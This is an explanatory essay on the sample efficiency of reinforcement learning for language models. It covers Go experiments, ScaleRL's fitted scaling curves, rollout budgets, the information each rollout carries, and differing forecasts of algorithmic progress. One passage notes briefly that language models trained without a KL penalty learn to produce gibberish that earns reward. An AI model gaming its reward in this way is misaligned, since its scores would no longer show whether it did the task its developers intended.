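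In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue that progress from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Their reason is that the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people already know. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards that come from the environment. Their argument largely concerns how far a learner can get, and it leaves open whether a human prior reduces the amount of experience an agent needs early in learning.

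In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token prediction teaches models superficial patterns they can't easily escape through later RL, and that models should learn to reason through RL from the beginning. AlphaGo Zero is imperfect evidence because DeepMind changed the network and other parts of the system when it stopped training on human games. Han and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on a 9×9 Go board, comparing an agent trained by RL alone with agents that first imitated 100 top players.

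The agent trained from scratch won 66% of its games against an imitation-trained agent with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and 92% when the coefficient was 0.5. The prior therefore did more harm the more tightly the KL penalty held the agent to it. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same policy. They argue that language models need such a penalty because otherwise they learn to produce gibberish that earns reward. But some experiments with program-checked rewards have used a coefficient of only 0.001. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable across the two settings, but the penalty probably constrained the Go agents much more. The win rates also compare finished agents, so they don't measure how many games each needed to reach a given strength.

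In a second experiment, a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had to pick out perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model first learned to imitate bare answers, it scored 100% on the training questions after RL but 80% on new ones. It had stopped writing out intermediate steps, so RL had no reasoning to strengthen. This shows that a badly chosen fine-tuning stage can narrow what a model tries, but not that pretraining does, because both versions started from the same pretrained model.

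Some of Han and colleagues' other evidence suggests the opposite. They asked models to write simple programs in an obscure language with only eight commands. GPT-4o never wrote one that copied a five-character input, while o1, which had received extensive RL after pretraining, succeeded 95% of the time. Both did badly at sorting. These are 2024 models, but the copying result suggests that RL can take a pretrained model well beyond the habits it learned from text.

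### Why Go could do without a prior

A Go agent that learns by self-play needs less from a prior because it earns rewards from the start. When a random player faces a copy of itself, one of them wins, so about half of all attempts earn the reward. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the success rate near the level where rewards carry the most information. A language model with random weights, by contrast, would almost never earn a reward, as Shen and colleagues point out. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens, which gives a particular ten-token answer a probability of about one in $10^{46}$, and they themselves call RL from scratch on natural language infeasible.

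Go also has exact rules, so a program can simulate any move perfectly and search ahead without first learning a model of the game. This makes moves much easier to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this reliance on a perfect model limits where AlphaGo's methods apply, and that AlphaGo Zero still needed a huge amount of data. Generating self-play games takes only computation. An agent that works on live websites or in a laboratory has no perfect simulator and can't generate endless attempts with computation alone, so the head start from human data is worth more there.

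Han and colleagues propose a way around the problem, which is to learn general reasoning skills on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary and transfer them to language later. This would replace human data with a different kind of prior. A small experiment suggests how much such a prior can save. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, trained a network on randomly generated decision problems with at most a few dozen situations each. The network reads a table of what the agent has seen so far and outputs a policy, so it can tackle a new problem without changing its weights. These are the median numbers of episodes each method needed:

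| Problem | Pretrained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5×5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The prior reduced the experience needed by a factor of 38 to 201 compared with Q-learning, but by a factor of only 1.7 to 8.8 compared with UCB-VI, which builds a model of the problem and explores it deliberately. A better algorithm therefore achieved much of the saving without pretraining, as BBF did on Atari and image shifts did for robots. The prior was also well suited to these tests because its training problems included grids. The method needs a complete list of possible situations, which no language task can provide.

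## Measured algorithmic gains in language-model RL, and what forecasters infer

Experiments on games can only suggest how much practice a better algorithm might save a language model. Measuring the saving requires changing the algorithm while keeping the pretrained model the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

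### A curve for RL training

Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, the model answered 1,000 held-out questions 16 times each. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of right answers to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computation used for RL, and $R_0$ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited computation. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. A recipe can therefore be better because its ceiling is higher (a larger A) or because it approaches its ceiling with less computation (a smaller $C_{\text{mid}}$ or a larger B).

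Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. When they ran the same recipe three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

The ceiling is less certain than these forecasts suggest. Shen and colleagues warn that the curve levels off only after very long training, so shorter runs can't reliably identify the ceiling, A. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of computation, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Both fit the observed training well, although the straight line has no ceiling.

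### Which choices mattered

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time. In large-scale RL, one program generates the answers and another computes the weight updates, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest gains. Replacing DAPO's loss function with CISPO, which limits a token's influence on an update without dropping the token, also raised the ceiling substantially. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly affected efficiency.

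They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. This time the ceilings were all about the same, even without the precision fix or with DAPO's loss. The gains overlap, as they did among the parts of EfficientZero, so adding them up would exaggerate the total.

The remaining difference was mainly in efficiency. With the ceiling held equal, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. Going from half of the total gain to 90% of it takes $9^{1/B}$ times as much computation, which is 3.0 times for CISPO and 3.5 times for DAPO. If both recipes reach the halfway point together, CISPO gets to 90% with about 14% less computation. This saving is useful, but it would take about five of that size to halve the computation.

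*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes a tidier division, in which data, answer-checker quality and context length can change the performance ceiling, while loss, sampling and numerical precision more directly affect efficiency. The precision result doesn't fit this division well, because the same fix raised the ceiling of a weak recipe but made little difference in a strong one.

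### Two recipes compared

Batch size shows how hard it can be to say which recipe is more efficient. The standard ScaleRL run used batches of 768 answers and had fitted values of A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, the values were 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. If the model solves 30% of the questions before RL, an assumption made here for illustration, the curves give these costs:

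| Score to reach | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5,300 GPU-hours | 19,300 GPU-hours |
| 60% | 14,900 GPU-hours | 33,300 GPU-hours |
| 62% | Never | 48,900 GPU-hours |

The smaller batch is 3.6 times as efficient as the larger one at a score of 55% and 2.2 times as efficient at 60%, but it can't reach 62%. The larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Researchers who compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would therefore reject the larger batch, even though it scores higher at 100,000. Korkmaz found a similar reversal on Atari between small and large amounts of play.

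### Computation and rollouts

These are savings in computation, whereas Dorner's measure counts samples, and the two can differ a lot. ScaleRL uses PipelineRL, a system that keeps the processors writing answers while the weights change. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, says that the techniques behind it raise throughput more than fourfold. The model can generate its rollouts in a quarter of the time and still need just as many.

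The largest efficiency gain that Khatri and colleagues report came from using a larger, better pretrained model with the same RL recipe. Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL computation. Scout also needs about twice as much computation per token, so if the two models' answers were similar in length, it needed less than a sixth as many rollouts.

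Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured budgets in rollouts, multiplying the number of questions per batch by the answers per question and the number of updates. For example, 32 questions with 8 answers each and 1,000 updates make 256,000 rollouts. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three base models, they found that the best number of answers per question grows with the budget and then levels off. Small groups of answers led to fast learning at first, but improvement stopped sooner. On questions the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further gain. On hard questions, the best group size levelled off earlier.

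They also found that penalties meant to keep the policy varied and close to its starting point helped on easy questions but destabilised training on hard ones. So even when measured in rollouts, a recipe's efficiency depends on the budget, the base model and the questions. A single figure for RL's efficiency gains would have to average over all three.

### Claimed gains at equal budgets

Several 2026 papers on language-model RL compared their methods with GRPO at the same budget. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) studies methods that let different models learn from each other's answers. An earlier method, HACPO, scored below GRPO in five of six equal-budget comparisons, by as much as 4.17 points. The paper's own method, GRAFT, beat ordinary GRPO in all six, by 0.66 to 4.46 points. For one pair of models, it won even when GRPO was given four times as many rollouts. The apparent saving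 of more than fourfold counts only each model's own rollouts and leaves out the partner's answers it also learned from.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports a gain in credit assignment, one of the problems that pretraining leaves mostly unsolved. Its method reached a best accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 56.2% for GRPO, and each of its five runs beat all five GRPO runs. The advantage held at three learning rates, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain it. This is stronger evidence than most papers offer, but it shows a higher score and not how many rollouts the method saves.

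All of these positive results come from the methods' inventors. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that competing methods can be so sensitive to their settings, and vary so much between runs, that it gave each one three tuning runs and kept the best configuration. A team that tunes its own method and runs the baseline once could easily find a spurious lead of a few points. Atari 100k had the same problem before researchers started using more seeds. The best-controlled results so far support real but modest gains, and nothing close to a tenfold saving.

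### Why there is no doubling time

Dorner could calculate doubling times for Atari because the agents all started from random weights, played the same games and had published learning curves. No one seems to have published a similar estimate for language models. It would require fixing a base model and a target score on questions the model has never seen, then counting the rollouts each year's best recipe needs to reach that score.

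Base models change from paper to paper, and a better-pretrained model improves faster under RL. If a 2026 recipe needs a quarter of the rollouts that a 2024 recipe needed on an older model, the newer model might explain the whole difference. The companies with the most RL experience also don't publish their recipes. Lambert says that finding the tricks that suit a particular model and dataset is a well-kept secret. Test problems also leak into pretraining data, so a new model may reach the target quickly because it has already seen some of the answers.

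In *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, a 2026 post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviews estimates of software progress and finds too little public data on post-training computation to estimate a trend. The closest figures he lists are an informal Anthropic estimate of 3× a year, published without explanation, and a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on some benchmarks. Both are about computation, and neither isolates the effect of the RL algorithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, RL's contribution can't be determined from this faster trend, because heavier use of RL arrived within months of other changes, such as more computation for each answer.

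Pretraining has something closer to the missing measurement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train the same small model on the same dataset to the same loss as fast as they can. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. That is a doubling time of about 18 months, at the slow end of Dorner's 10-to-18-month range for Atari. The estimate measures computation on a pretraining task, so it can't substitute for a measurement of RL, but a contest that froze the base model and counted rollouts could provide one.

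### Unpublished gains

Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, so they must reason indirectly. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects RL to become more sample-efficient through better algorithms, including architectures and optimisers that also make pretraining more efficient, and through smarter models, especially smarter base models. He also expects that enough RL in one domain makes RL in others more efficient. He concedes that there isn't great public evidence of recent gains from RL algorithms, and that the many papers reporting them are hard to trust. He still infers that AI companies have probably made substantial gains, because they have strong reasons to look for them.

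His cost estimates show how strong those reasons are. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guesses that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1, and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task. At the top of both ranges, training on a million tasks would cost $1 billion, so halving the number of rollouts would save $500 million.

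Companies' strong incentives to try don't guarantee success. Lambert adds some further support, recalling that employees of leading companies said GRPO was far behind their own methods. He agrees if they meant GRPO in its original form. Such remarks are hard to check, and a method can be much more stable or have much higher throughput without needing fewer rollouts.

Greenblatt doesn't compare his view with the game-era record, but it is compatible with improvement at the full game-era rate, with part of that improvement coming from better base models. He also expects steady trends across AI, because they are the sum of many advances that each look large to the people working on them. The inference about algorithms would look wrong if someone ran a leading company's 2024 and 2026 recipes on the same base model, with equal tuning, and found that they needed about the same number of rollouts.

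### Little information per rollout

The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. He estimates that a token late in pretraining still supplies about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt supplies at most one bit, the same limit that Thinking Machines gave. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for software tasks that take a million tokens.

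Counted in rollouts, the picture is different. Longer tasks make each sample more expensive without lowering the most it can teach.

One can take this as a hard limit. If a model has to learn 100,000 bits about what earns reward, and each rollout supplies at most one bit, then no algorithm can learn them in fewer than 100,000 rollouts. On this reading, the game-era rate could recur only until RL gets near the limit. After that, only better pretraining or richer feedback would help.

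By the same numbers, current methods may use far more rollouts than the limit requires, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. The 13-parameter experiment used up to 90,000 rollouts to find a 208-bit update. In principle, 208 perfectly informative outcomes would be enough, about 430 times fewer. No practical algorithm could choose its attempts that well, and many of the rollouts carried much less than one bit, but closing even a small part of that gap would be a large gain. The limit also rises if the environment returns more than pass or fail. Ord mentions partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Error messages and web pages contain far more to learn from, much as the next screen did for SPR.

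Ord doesn't fully accept either reading. He points out that a limit on the available information isn't a measure of what a model learns, and that knowing whether it succeeded may be more useful to the model than the wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the drawback is a lack of breadth, with RL producing great skill in the areas it covers and little elsewhere. Greenblatt, by contrast, expects RL in one domain to help in others. Tests of transfer between domains could help settle the disagreement.

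If researchers can cut the number of rollouts needed several-fold while keeping a pass-or-fail reward, the hard limit can't be what holds RL back today. The more hopeful reading would lose support if methods that learn from richer feedback kept failing to beat well-tuned GRPO at the same number of rollouts.

### Slow algorithms and better data

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that learning algorithms for language models have improved exponentially at anything near the rates people quote. He credits the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with a huge gain. He thinks other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than ten times as efficient, or about 30% a year. He estimates a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token,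 less than 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps two for everything else. He treats engineering optimisations separately because they have a ceiling, such as a processor being busy 100% of the time.

Byrnes puts RLVR in a separate category of changes that he thinks can't really be expressed as efficiency, so his estimate provides little direct evidence about RL. He also stresses that he wrote quickly and has never trained a language model. One commenter objects that RLVR can be measured as efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger model trained without it. Another lists 15 innovations that the tests left out, including GRPO. Gundlach replied that his study ended in mid-2023 and that he never meant it to cover RL.

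If RL algorithms improved at Byrnes's 30% a year, efficiency would double about every 32 months, which is between a third and a little over half of the Atari rate. He leans towards a still less favourable view, that researchers quickly get near the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. RL on language models would then make its large gains early and slow down. It would count against this view if many small changes kept halving the rollouts needed on one frozen model, year after year.

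Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* guesses that the computation needed to match an existing capability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess for software progress is 10× a year, with an interval from 2 to 50. These figures conflict with Byrnes's less than they seem to, because they include gains from better data. Ho thinks most of the progress may come from data, including synthetic text and RL environments. Another part may come from a few innovations that help more as training grows, and he cites the recipe comparisons by Khatri and colleagues as an example in RL. If better data accounted for, for example, four-fifths of a tenfold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, everything else would contribute about 1.6× a year.

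In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further and says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, he argues, but they can't copy private training tricks that way, so data must be driving most of the progress. His argument is suggestive, but tricks spread too, and Lambert expects good recipes to leak out of the leading companies and reappear in public work.

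If Ho and Patel are right, algorithms alone would repeat only a minority of the overall gains, and perhaps a small one. But better data can also reduce the number of rollouts. Developers can choose a language model's practice questions, whereas an Atari agent has to practise the game it is tested on. Questions that the model sometimes solves give GRPO far more useful groups than ones it almost never solves. ScaleRL already selects questions in a small way, by dropping those the model gets right at least 90% of the time. Anyone making a fair comparison with games would have to decide whether to count such savings, which Atari researchers could not make.

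Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. A useful RL experiment would train the same base model four times, once for each combination of old or new training recipe and old or new question set, and count the rollouts each run needs to reach the same score on unseen problems. If the new recipe saved more rollouts than the new questions did, that would count against the view that data explains most of the progress.
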